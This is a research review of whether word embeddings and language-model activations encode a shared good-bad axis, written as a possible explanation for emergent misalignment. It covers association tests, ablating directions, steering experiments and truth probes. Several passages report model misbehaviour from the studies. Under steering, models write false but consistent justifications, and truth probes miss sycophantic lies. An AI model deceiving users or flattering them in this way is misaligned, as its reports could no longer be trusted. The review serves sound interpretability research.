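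Part of this disagreement is about where to draw the axes, as with power and danger. Excitement and distress both involve high arousal, so turning the axes by 45 degrees gives one dimension from unpleasant to pleasant and another from calm to aroused. Donald Green, Susan Goldman and Peter Salovey argued in 1993 that measurement error also makes happiness and sadness look less opposed than they are. But Jeff Larsen and colleagues reported in 2001 that people were much more likely to say they felt both happy and sad just after watching the film *Life Is Beautiful* than before it. Most plausibly, good and bad feelings usually oppose each other but sometimes occur together.

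The semantic differential can't show whether good and bad are opposite ends of one dimension or two separate dimensions. A person who finds something both very good and very bad has to mark the middle of the scale, just like a person who finds it neither. Subtracting a language model's average activations on bad text from those on good text has a similar flaw. It would produce a single direction from bad to good even if good text activated one direction and bad text another.

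### Ratings and conduct

Fennell and Baddeley also changed people's ratings of an object by pairing it with rewards and punishments, so experience can move something along the good–bad axis. In emergent misalignment, learning about one thing must also change behaviour towards other things. Even a very strong correlation across ratings of words doesn't show that this happens. For example, people may rate kind things as clean, but a person who becomes crueller won't necessarily wash less.

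## Pleasant and unpleasant directions in word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually about 300 of them, that represents one word. A program calculates the numbers from a large collection of text, based on which other words tend to appear near that word. Words that appear near similar words, such as "cat" and "dog", have similar vectors. The differences between vectors can also carry meaning. For example, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king".

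Although word vectors can't answer questions, they are a good place to look for an evaluative axis because they contain only patterns from ordinary text. If good and bad words lie in different directions in word vectors, a language model could learn the same pattern from the same kind of text. Word vectors are also easier to interpret than activations. Plisiecki (2026) points out in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* that each word has one fixed vector, which carries little trace of punctuation or the word's position in a sentence. But if a word has several senses, its vector blends them all.

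### The association test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, *Science*, 2017) introduced the best-known test for pleasant and unpleasant associations in word vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test. "Embedding" is another name for a word's vector. The test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words. People are much quicker to label flowers as pleasant and insects as unpleasant than the other way round. The version for vectors measures cosine similarity instead of speed.

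The test needs a list A of pleasant words and a list B of unpleasant ones. The association of a word w is

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

If "rose" has an average cosine of 0.22 with the pleasant words and 0.15 with the unpleasant ones, its association is 0.07. The test then compares two groups of words, X and Y:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

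Suppose the flowers "rose" and "tulip" have associations of 0.07 and 0.01, and the insects "bee" and "maggot" have −0.01 and −0.07. The group means are 0.04 and −0.04, which differ by 0.08. The standard deviation of the four associations is 0.05, so the effect size is 0.08 / 0.05 = 1.6. The maximum is 2, which occurs when all the flowers share one association and all the insects share a lower one.

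The 2016 draft of the article, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, gives results for vectors trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. The names of 25 flowers were more strongly associated with pleasant words than the names of 25 insects were, with an effect size of 1.50. The chance that a random regrouping of the words would produce so large a difference was less than one in ten million. Musical instruments were more strongly associated with pleasant words than weapons were, with a similar effect size of 1.53.

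The test also found racial prejudice, with names common among European Americans closer to the pleasant words than names common among African Americans (effect size 1.41). A name doesn't describe anything good or bad, so the difference must come from how people write about those who have it or from the texts in which it appears. A word can therefore gain a position on a good–bad scale just from the text around it.

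The test measures how cleanly two groups of words separate, and even a very small difference can separate them cleanly if it is consistent. If we divide every association in the example by ten, the standard deviation also shrinks by ten and the effect size is still 1.6. An effect size of 1.5 therefore doesn't mean that pleasantness makes up a large part of a word's vector. The result also depends on which pleasant and unpleasant words are used. For names from a famous experiment with fake résumés, the effect size was 1.50 with one pair of lists and 1.28 with another. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) reports that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proved in 2019 that the test systematically overestimates bias.

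For the question of a shared axis, there is a more basic limitation. If every vector has length 1, a word's association is just its dot product with one fixed vector:

s(w) = w · (average pleasant vector − average unpleasant vector)

This is the same method that produces a direction from the average activations for kind and cruel sentences. The test therefore assumes an evaluative direction and measures where words fall along it, and it would produce a direction even if no common axis existed. Suppose moral goodness and beauty are perpendicular, with "honest" at (1, 0), "murder" at (−1, 0), "sunrise" at (0, 1) and "filth" at (0, −1). Subtracting the average of the two bad words from the average of the two good ones gives (1, 1). "Saint" at (1, 0) and "rose" at (0, 1) both score 1 along this direction, although their vectors are perpendicular.

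The real lists mix different kinds of good and bad in this way. The pleasant words include "honest", "health", "diploma" and "rainbow", and the unpleasant ones include "murder", "cancer", "poverty" and "vomit". The flower–insect result shows that flower words resemble the pleasant words on average, but "honest" and "rainbow" still may not share a direction.

### Valence across languages and centuries

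The association test compares groups, but a good–bad scale should also place individual words correctly. In *ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages*, Toney-Wails and Caliskan (2020) scored each word by its association with the same 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, divided by the standard deviation of its cosines with all 50. For seven sets of English word vectors, the correlation between these scores and people's ratings of 399 words was between 0.82 and 0.88. The vectors came from different programs and different texts, and none had been trained to predict ratings.

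The choice of words probably raised the correlation. *VAST* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), a later study of language models, notes that most of the 399 words are very pleasant or very unpleasant, and "love" is easier to tell from "torture" than "chair" is from "table". Still, a correlation of 0.88 leaves little doubt that the vectors contain information about valence.

The result also holds in other languages and in older English. Toney-Wails and Caliskan tested seven languages and found correlations from 0.73 in Turkish to 0.87 in English. They also tested vectors that other researchers had trained on English text from each decade between 1800 and 1990. The correlations with ratings that students gave in the 1980s stayed between 0.75 and 0.82, so most of these words seem to have kept their valence for two centuries.

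Gender stereotypes varied more across the seven languages. The variance of effect sizes was 0.45 for the association of men with science and women with the arts, compared with 0.13 for flowers and insects and 0.09 for instruments and weapons. Part of the difference came from grammar. In Polish, the stereotype appeared reversed because most of the science words on the list are grammatically feminine.

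*Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) compared the valence directions in English, Polish and French word vectors and found them highly similar, especially in English and Polish. They differed less clearly across languages than the directions for arousal and dominance did. This fits Osgood's finding that very different cultures share a good–bad scale. It also makes it more plausible that models trained by different companies on different mixtures of text would learn similar directions.

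### Removing a direction

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word vectors trained on Google News so that they could remove it. They took ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences weren't parallel, partly because many words have extra meanings, such as "man" used as an exclamation. But one principal component accounted for most of the variance in the differences, and they used it as the gender direction.

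The words for jobs lay along the line from "she" to "he" in an order that largely matched gender stereotypes, with "homemaker" and "nurse" at the "she" end and "maestro" and "skipper" at the "he" end. Their positions correlated at 0.51 with how strongly crowd workers associated the jobs with women or men.

They also found that the gender direction linked words with no obvious connection. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". Removing the gender direction from the vectors reduced the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" by 67%, but barely changed the similarity between "pitcher" and "softball". "Receptionist" is close to "softball" mainly because both words lean towards the female end of the direction, whereas pitchers actually play softball. According to the shared-axis explanation of emergent misalignment, insecure code and cruelty are linked in the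 same way, through a good-versus-bad direction instead of a gender direction.

To remove the bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues set the projection onto the gender direction to zero for every word that should be gender-neutral. This is ablation applied to word vectors instead of activations. By their measure, this removed the bias completely, since "nurse" was now no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that most of the bias remained. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words from the original vectors, then grouped their altered vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the removal. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original bias correctly 88.88% of the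 time, down from 98.25%. A second method, which tried to confine gender to a single number in each vector during training, did no better, with the classifier correct 96.53% of the time.

The bias survived because ablation changes only one direction. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so its old position on the gender direction can still be inferred from those words. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it.

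Removing an evaluative direction could easily leave similar traces. "Murder" would probably stay close to "poison" and "assault" even after someone removed the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. So if ablating a direction fails to stop misaligned behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the direction played no part in spreading it. This may also be why, in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removing a few directions after training worked much less well than blocking them throughout. By the end of training, the change might have been stored in other directions too. But classifiers can exploit information that a model never uses, so Gonen and Goldberg's result doesn't show that the leftover traces would affect behaviour.

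### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the idea of a gender direction to right and wrong. They used BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. Pairs that differ only in morality are hard to find, so they chose a set of positive actions such as helping, negative actions such as lying and stealing, and neutral actions. They put each action into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and averaged the sentence vectors for that action. They took the first principal component of these averages as the *moral direction*.

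The moral direction explained 25.64% of the variance, and none of the other leading components had much to do with right and wrong. Its scores for new phrases correlated strongly with people's moral judgments in two studies. In an older model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first two components explained 12.11% and 7.86%, and no single moral direction stood out. Schramowski and colleagues take this as a sign that better language models have clearer moral directions, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

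The researchers chose the actions partly because an earlier study had found them to be strongly positive or negative, so we would expect good versus bad to be the largest difference among them. This makes the finding less impressive than it sounds. The actions also differ in how pleasant they are, so a direction that separates "love" from "steal" might represent morality, pleasantness or a mixture of the two.

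Context is a harder test for a single scale. Schramowski and colleagues asked 29 students about simple actions, such as killing, and more detailed versions, such as killing time, and found that the added detail changed their judgments significantly. Scores along BERT's direction were reasonable for many such phrases, but having a gun scored negatively in every context they tried, including self-defence, on which people's opinions varied.

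They also used BERT's moral scores to guide GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, away from producing toxic text. This worked better than earlier methods, which shows that the direction is useful for judging text. But the direction came from BERT, so the result doesn't show that GPT-2 has a similar direction or relies on one.

### From fixed vectors to activations

In a language model, a word's activation depends on the rest of the sentence and changes from layer to layer. Wolfe and Caliskan adapted the valence test to language models. They placed each word in a neutral sentence ("This is" followed by the word), in a random Reddit comment, and in sentences that matched its valence or clashed with it. A clashing sentence might state that it is very unpleasant to think of love.

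In layer 8 of GPT-2's 12 layers, context hardly affected the correlation with human ratings, which differed by no more than 0.01 between neutral, random and clashing sentences. By layer 11, the correlation was 0.76 for neutral sentences but only 0.55 for clashing ones, so the activation for "love" had taken on some of the unpleasantness of the words before it. This matters for emergent misalignment because a shared direction could only spread badness between subjects if the model can represent things as good or bad depending on the situation, rather than giving each word a fixed score.

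In the top layer, the correlation for neutral sentences dropped to 0.32 because other information was hiding valence. Eight of the 768 numbers in each activation accounted for more than 80% of its length, and they mostly carried information about sentence structure that helps predict the next word. When Wolfe and Caliskan removed the eight largest principal components, the correlation rose to 0.76.

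A model can therefore have an evaluative direction that is far from its largest, and a direction that accounts for most of the variance may have nothing to do with meaning. Researchers who look for a shared good–bad direction by taking the first principal component of raw activations could easily find a direction that tracks grammar instead.

### Twenty-eight scales in modern language models

The studies so far looked for one direction at a time. Kozlowski and colleagues measured 28 and examined how they relate to each other, which is much closer to what Osgood did with people. Their human data came from a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated words on scales such as kind–cruel, foolish–wise and soft–hard. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale. They kept 301 words that are single tokens in the models.

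Kozlowski and colleagues studied the *input embeddings* of Google's Gemma-3, in versions with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and of several sizes of Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. Input embeddings are the fixed vectors that a language model looks up for each token before its first layer. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, subtracted one word's vector from the other's in each pair, scaled the differences to length 1 and averaged them. A word's position on the scale is the cosine similarity between its vector and that average.

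These positions correlated with people's ratings at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the scale. The relationships between scales matched more closely. One such relationship is that people who rate something as kind also tend to rate it as soft. Kozlowski and colleagues computed the correlation between every pair of scales, once from the human ratings and once from the positions in Gemma-3-12B. The two sets of correlations agreed at 0.82 for the survey words and 0.73 when they used the model's whole vocabulary.

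Principal component analysis then reduced the 28 scales to a few dimensions. The first three components accounted for between 40% and 55% of the variance, whereas three components of 28 unrelated scales would account for about 11%. In all three Gemma models, bad–good had the highest loading on the first component, as it did in the survey. This is good evidence that these embeddings contain a general evaluative dimension. The choice of scales could inflate that dimension's share of the variance, as in human studies, but that choice can't easily explain why the model's pattern of correlations resembles the human one so closely.

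The resemblance is only partial. In the Gemma models, the second component is closer to vividness than to Osgood's potency. The pairs blank–colorful and bland–savory rank highest on it, with words such as "plain" at one end and "spicy" at the other. The third component roughly matches activity. The results for Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 were similar but moderately weaker.

### How much do the scales overlap?

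Two scales can correlate across words even if their directions are perpendicular, because the words that are high on one may also be high on the other. So Kozlowski and colleagues also measured the cosine similarities between the directions. Many pairs were nearly perpendicular, with cosines below 0.05. Many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, which is more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions but far too small for the scales to share a single direction. The cosines correlated at 0.76 with the human correlations, so the overlaps are not random.

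These overlaps may still be a nuisance that researchers should remove. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed doing so with *whitening*, which stretches and squeezes the space until the words vary equally in every direction and the dimensions no longer correlate. In the earlier example with kind–cruel and clean–dirty scales, the words' variance was 1.6 along general goodness and 0.4 along the difference between kindness and cleanliness. Whitening divides the first coordinate by √1.6 ≈ 1.26 and the second by √0.4 ≈ 0.63. Both variances become 1, and the correlation between kindness and cleanliness falls from 0.6 to 0.

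When Kozlowski and colleagues whitened the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between scales is part of the meaning. People draw partly on general goodness when they judge how kind something is, so removing general goodness from a measure of kindness makes it match their judgments less well. This is plausible, but whitening also magnifies directions in which words hardly vary. Some of those directions may be noise, which could explain part of the drop.

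Plisiecki recommends whitening and removing the largest components as simple ways to make word vectors easier to interpret, and removing components did help in GPT-2. The results are compatible because Wolfe and Caliskan removed a few huge components that encoded grammar, while whitening flattens every large component, including any that represents goodness.

### Moving a word along one scale

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested whether the overlaps affect what a model writes. They asked each model whether it associated a word, such as "winter", more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. They then shifted the embedding of "winter" along a different scale, such as ugly–beautiful, by 35% of the embedding's length. After rescaling the embedding to its original length, they asked again. They averaged the results over ten pairs of antonyms and both orders of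 the two options.

Shifting the word "winter" toward "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across all pairs of scales, these side effects grew in proportion to the cosine similarity between the two scales' directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest Gemma model, the side effect averaged about 10 percentage points. The side effects were smaller in the two larger models but followed the same pattern.

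Part of this follows from geometry. If two directions have a cosine of 0.2, moving a word by 0.35 along one also moves it by 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.07 along the other. But the model's answer might not change, because the altered embedding still has to pass through every layer. The experiment therefore shows that the models use these directions, at least when they describe words.

Where the cosine between two scales is 0.1 to 0.3, pushing a word along one scale moves it 10% to 30% as far along the other. In the toy model of fine-tuning, behaviour in an unrelated domain changed 47% as much as behaviour in the trained domain. If the directions that control behaviour overlap no more than these scales do, a shared axis would produce some spread, but less than in the toy model. It would produce hardly any between the many pairs of scales that are almost perpendicular.

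That condition is very uncertain, because Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word's embedding and measured how the model described that word. Calling winter cruel does not make a model cruel, and they did not train the model. Input embeddings also come before all the processing that determines how a model treats a user. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the same approach deeper in the network, using activations for 360 words and 32 scales in Llama-3 and Qwen3 models. The structure emerged clearly there too, but at different depths. The analysis used a layer 30% of the way through a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and one halfway through a model with 70 billion.

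## Do moral, factual, grammatical and economic judgments share a direction?

Language models judge whether a policy deserves support, whether a sum is correct and whether a sentence is grammatical. If one good–bad direction spans unrelated domains, it should contribute to all of these judgments.

### One axis for support, sentiment and truth

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that different kinds of judgment share a single axis. Most of their experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They gave the model 175 statements on 40 topics, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and asked for its opinion in two formats, a choice between A (support) and B (oppose) and a rating from 0 to 9.

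They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answered, in all 48 layers. They then computed the first principal component of the activations for 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half. The components from the two formats correlated most strongly at layer 28, at 0.761. At that layer, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance and correlated at 0.892 with the model's choices. No other component correlated with those choices above 0.3.

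This result is unsurprising because the prompts differ only in the statement and the model is about to give one of two answers, so the largest difference between the activations should be which answer is coming. The same direction also affected other tasks, which is more interesting.

When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards "support" at layer 28, it also rated news headlines as more positive. The headline task used the answer letters M and N instead of A and B, and the effect also appeared on a 0–9 scale, so the axis doesn't just represent the letter A. They had chosen a range of steering strengths in which the model's opinions on the value statements changed steadily, which guaranteed an effect on those opinions but not on the headline ratings.

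They then showed the model a row of X's followed by two words and asked it to pick one. In 80 pairs, one word was good and the other bad, such as "honest" and "deceptive". The other 20 pairs were neutral, such as "apple" and "banana". Steering towards support strongly increased the model's preference for the good words (a slope of 0.795) but had no detectable effect on the neutral pairs (0.03).

Finally, Lu and colleagues compared the judgment axis with two others derived the same way. They took a valence axis from the model's activations as it classified single words as positive or negative, and a truth axis from its activations as it marked 100 statements about alphabetical order, such as "a comes before b", as right or wrong. The words' projections onto the judgment and valence axes correlated at 0.964, and the alphabet statements' projections onto the judgment and truth axes correlated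 at 0.995. They therefore call the judgment axis the *valence–assent axis*, where valence refers to what is good and assent to what the model accepts as true.

The researchers found a similar axis in all eight models they tested, which came from four companies and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. It lay between 42% and 74% of the way through the layers, and steering along it changed every model's judgments of headlines.

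### Reasoning that follows the verdict

Steering along the axis also affected the reasoning that models wrote before answering. When Lu and colleagues asked whether one word comes before another in the alphabet and steered the models towards the wrong answer, the models often gave false reasons for it. For instance, one put "ice" before "house" and claimed that i comes before h. On the question of whether toads are frogs, steering towards "no" produced an argument about their differences, and steering towards "yes" produced one about their classification. On 30 factual questions, stronger steering towards the wrong answer led to more of these false but consistent arguments in all eight models.

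Steering also changed the opinions Qwen2.5-14B expressed in its own words about debatable claims. Under the strongest steering towards opposition, 66.7% of its arguments were still sound, compared with 36.7% under the strongest steering towards support.

But steering sometimes changed the verdict without changing the stated reasoning. In one published transcript, the steered Qwen2.5-14B correctly worked out that "house" comes before "ice", then answered "right" to the claim that "ice" comes first. In another, the 7-billion-parameter version made the mistake about i and h without steering, so not every bad argument in these experiments came from steering.

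### Are the axes the same direction?

Correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 look like proof that the axes are identical, but data that fall into two clusters can produce correlations this high from perpendicular directions. Suppose that in a two-dimensional model, activations before a "yes" cluster around (5, 5) and activations before a "no" cluster around (−5, −5). Within each cluster, both coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Take the two coordinates as directions, so that their cosine similarity is 0. The variance along each is 25 + 1 = 26 and the covariance is 25, so the projections correlate at

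25 / 26 = 0.96

The correlation is high only because both directions separate "yes" from "no". Within either cluster it is zero.

Lu and colleagues also compared the directions themselves, and the figures in the supplement are much lower. In Qwen2.5-14B, the judgment axis correlated at 0.556 with the valence axis and 0.640 with the truth axis. These correlations across the vectors' entries are close to cosine similarities, so squaring them gives the approximate share of one direction that lies along the other, about 31% and 41%. Across the eight models, the correlations ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 with the valence axis and from 0.382 to 0.804 with the truth axis. These values are far above chance, but they don't show a single direction. Some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is probably noise, since even the two formats of the original task correlated at only 0.761.

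One can argue that the projections are the better measure. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out that activations vary along surprisingly few directions: effectively fewer than 100 in their data, out of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can differ greatly in the remaining dimensions and still classify every sentence the same way. They therefore weight cosine similarity by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

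cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv))

This weighted cosine predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one kind of truth would work on another (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine).

The formula also gives the correlation between projections onto u and v. Lu and colleagues' 0.964 and 0.995 are therefore weighted cosines, and they show that the axes sort those words and alphabet statements almost identically. But a push along u moves an activation along v in proportion to the ordinary cosine, so 0.556 and 0.640 are more relevant to whether training in one domain would shift a model in another.

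### Goodness or agreement?

The axis might also represent agreement instead of goodness. In every judgment task, the favourable answer ("support", "positive" or "right") also expressed agreement. Asking whether a statement is *false* could separate the two, because answering yes would mean rejecting the statement. Some of the debatable claims could have served the same purpose, since agreeing that unpaid internships should be banned means disapproving of them, but Lu and colleagues report only the average effect over all 30 claims.

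In the controls, changing the answer letters shows that the axis isn't tied to one token, and the neutral pairs show that steering doesn't disturb every choice. The test with good and bad words is the best evidence that the axis represents goodness rather than agreement, because the model had no statement to agree with. But the good words included "support", "true" and "correct". The 0.795 slope covers all 80 pairs, so a large effect on words like these could hide a smaller one on "kind" and "cruel".

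The alphabet task suggests that the axis follows the model's answers more than the truth. Gemma-2-9B got only 51% of the alphabet questions right. Scores along the axis perfectly separated the statements it answered "right" to from those it answered "wrong" to (AUC 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing), but separated true statements from false ones much less well (AUC 0.706). The axis predicted the model's answers better than the truth in seven of the eight models, all but the largest, Qwen2.5-72B.

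Lu and colleagues mostly accept this reading. They describe the axis as a signal for assent and expect it to have little influence on the answer to a direct question such as 3 + 8. This makes the axis a weaker explanation for emergent misalignment. A model that learns to write insecure code hasn't learned to disagree, so it's unclear why the training would move it along an axis of agreement.

### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

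*Value Entanglement* avoids this problem by varying different kinds of good independently. The researchers wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. They made three more versions of each sentence, each with more grammatical errors than the last, for a total of 68. The worst version of the kidney sentence was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". For a second set of 68, they added an irrelevant object to each action at four prices. In the kidney sentence, the nurse's watch ranged from a Casio to a Patek Philippe.

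One group of people rated the first set for morality and another rated it for grammar, on scales from −10 to 10. Their average ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while Qwen2.5-7B's ratings correlated at 0.46. For grammar, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water that contained the error "my retirement saving". On the second set, its ratings of morality and price correlated at 0.73.

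Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and hardly at all with grammar or price, but morality had some influence on its ratings of grammar and price. A shared axis could produce this asymmetry if murder moves an activation much further along it than a misplaced plural does. The test sentences would make that more likely, since their moral differences were extreme and their grammatical differences were fairly ordinary.

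The amount of mixing varied widely between models. The table's grammar column compares each model's grammar ratings with people's moral ratings. The human figure for this comparison is again about 0.05.

| Model | Weights | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with model's own moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Closed | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
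| Qwen2.5-7B | Open | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Open | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Open | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Closed | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.09 | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Most closed models kept morality and grammar apart, though the older GPT-3.5 mixed them more than any other model listed here. Some small closed models mixed morality with price. The open Kimi K2.5 also kept morality, grammar and price apart, so being closed doesn't seem to be what matters. Model size didn't predict mixing either. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests something about training is responsible.

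Models that rated prices accurately seldom mixed price with morality, while the ratings of those that mixed them most barely tracked the real prices. The mixing may therefore arise because a model that can't estimate what a watch costs instead rates how good or bad the sentence sounds. The prompt might have encouraged this by asking for "the value of the purchasable good". Such a fallback would still be evidence that the model has a general notion of goodness, but not that price and morality share a direction whenever the model processes prices. People never rated the prices, so it's unknown how accurate they would have been.

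### Is it just surprise?

Ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of atrocities are both rare, so a model might rate both badly because they are unexpected. The researchers tested this with *perplexity*, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity correlated at −0.589 with grammar ratings but only −0.149 with moral ratings. Moral and grammar ratings still correlated strongly after controlling for perplexity. The article prints this correlation as 0.0491, but a value that small couldn't reach the reported significance with 68 sentences, so the intended figure is probably 0.491. On new sentences with perplexity matched across the levels of grammar, the correlation was 0.40. Surprise therefore explains little of the correlation between moral and grammar ratings, at least in this model.

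### What the moral direction does to other ratings

The researchers also built directions in the activations for grammar and price, in the same way as their morality vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between the 68 sentences' projections onto the moral and grammatical directions peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. The projections for morality and price correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 in layer 17, and the other two models examined in detail also showed negative correlations in their middle layers. A single good-versus-bad axis doesn't predict this reversal, which possibly occurs because expensive things aren't clearly good. The price direction ran from items such as a paper airplane to ones such as a superyacht, and people often write about luxury with disapproval.

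To test whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, the researchers intervened on it while the model answered. Intervening in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B reduced the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, as expected. It also made the model better at the other tasks. Grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Results were similar in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-Small-24B. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, didn't change consistently.

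The researchers call the intervention "double ablation", but it doesn't remove the direction. It subtracts an activation's projection twice instead of once, which reverses it. With the toy activation (2, 1) and direction d = (0.8, 0.6), the projection is 2.2, so double ablation gives

(2, 1) − 2 × 2.2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.52, −1.64)

The new projection is −2.2. Ordinary ablation didn't produce reliable results even on the moral ratings. The experiment shows that the moral direction can influence ratings of grammar and price, which is evidence that the model uses it across domains. But the improvement may have come from a reversed moral signal at one layer cancelling the signal from other layers. The 0.55 figure is also the best result from any layer, and the effect varied between layers.

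The mixing doesn't depend on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, since all three models showed correlated projections both before and after it. The article's discussion describes the mixing as equal before and after, but that holds only for the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-Small-24B, the correlations differed by 1.07 for grammar and 1.31 for price at the layers compared. Correlations can't differ by more than 1 unless they have opposite signs, so the training must have reversed the relationship at those layers.

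Closed models don't expose their activations, so the researchers used *embedding models* from OpenAI and Google, which turn a text into a single vector. In OpenAI's embeddings, sentences' positions on a moral scale and a grammatical scale correlated at 0.80. This is weak evidence that GPT models mix moral and grammatical judgments internally, because the grammatical scale hardly measured grammar. It correlated at 0.14 with people's grammar ratings and 0.68 with their moral ratings. The researchers built it from phrases such as "well written" and "poorly written", which might have produced a general scale of praise.

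### Does truth have its own direction?

If truth is a kind of good, a model might represent true versus false along the same direction as kind versus cruel. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models contain directions that separate true statements from false ones, and that a probe trained on one set of statements often works on another. Later work supports the existence of these directions but has found more limits on how far they generalise.

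A probe might succeed by picking up on wording instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that wording alone predicted truth little better than guessing on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. But the published probes trained on statements that one number is larger than another scored only 0.07 and 0.55 on statements that one number is smaller than another. The score of 0.07 is far worse than guessing, presumably because the probe had learned that the first number should be bigger, which gives the wrong answer when "larger" becomes "smaller".

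Negation causes a similar problem in early layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on those facts from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, they labelled true statements containing "not" as false and false ones as true. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. A direction that looks like truth in an early layer may therefore represent only whether the words in a sentence belong together. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that more capable models are more likely to have one.

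Ying and colleagues tested the link between truth and morality most directly. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical or unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. So a direction that separates true definitions from false ones also helps to separate good conduct from bad, as we would expect if the model had a shared evaluative axis.

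The same probes almost completely failed to detect *sycophantic* lies, in which a model changes its answer to match the user's opinion, with an AUC of about 0.55. They failed similarly when the model had been told to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instructions. But a single probe trained on every kind of data together worked well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain a spectrum of truth directions, some general, some specific to one domain, and some shared by a few.

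To separate these, they trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction and trained another, repeating this several times. The first five directions worked across domains, so even general truth takes more than one direction to represent. After removing the general directions, they still found others that worked in one domain but were close to chance elsewhere.

Steering along the general direction also worked poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along directions specific to one domain raised the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of an incorrect one by about 5% on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. Both effects are small, and the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts. Still, this is a clear case of a direction that spans many domains but doesn't improve behaviour when used for steering.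 Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be just a sum of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found strong steering effects, perhaps because the tasks differed. Their models had to judge a statement, whereas Ying and colleagues measured whether a model could recall an answer. An axis of agreement should strongly affect judgments and have much less effect on recall.

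Training can also reduce the overlap between domains. In the base model from the Llama-3.3-70B family, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74. In the chat model, the AUC fell to 0.62. Fine-tuning may therefore change the directions themselves as well as move the model along them.

### Separate moral concerns

Morality itself may not have a single direction. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides moral judgment into concerns such as care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate probe for each of these six in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one concern from neutral sentences with similar wording and topics.

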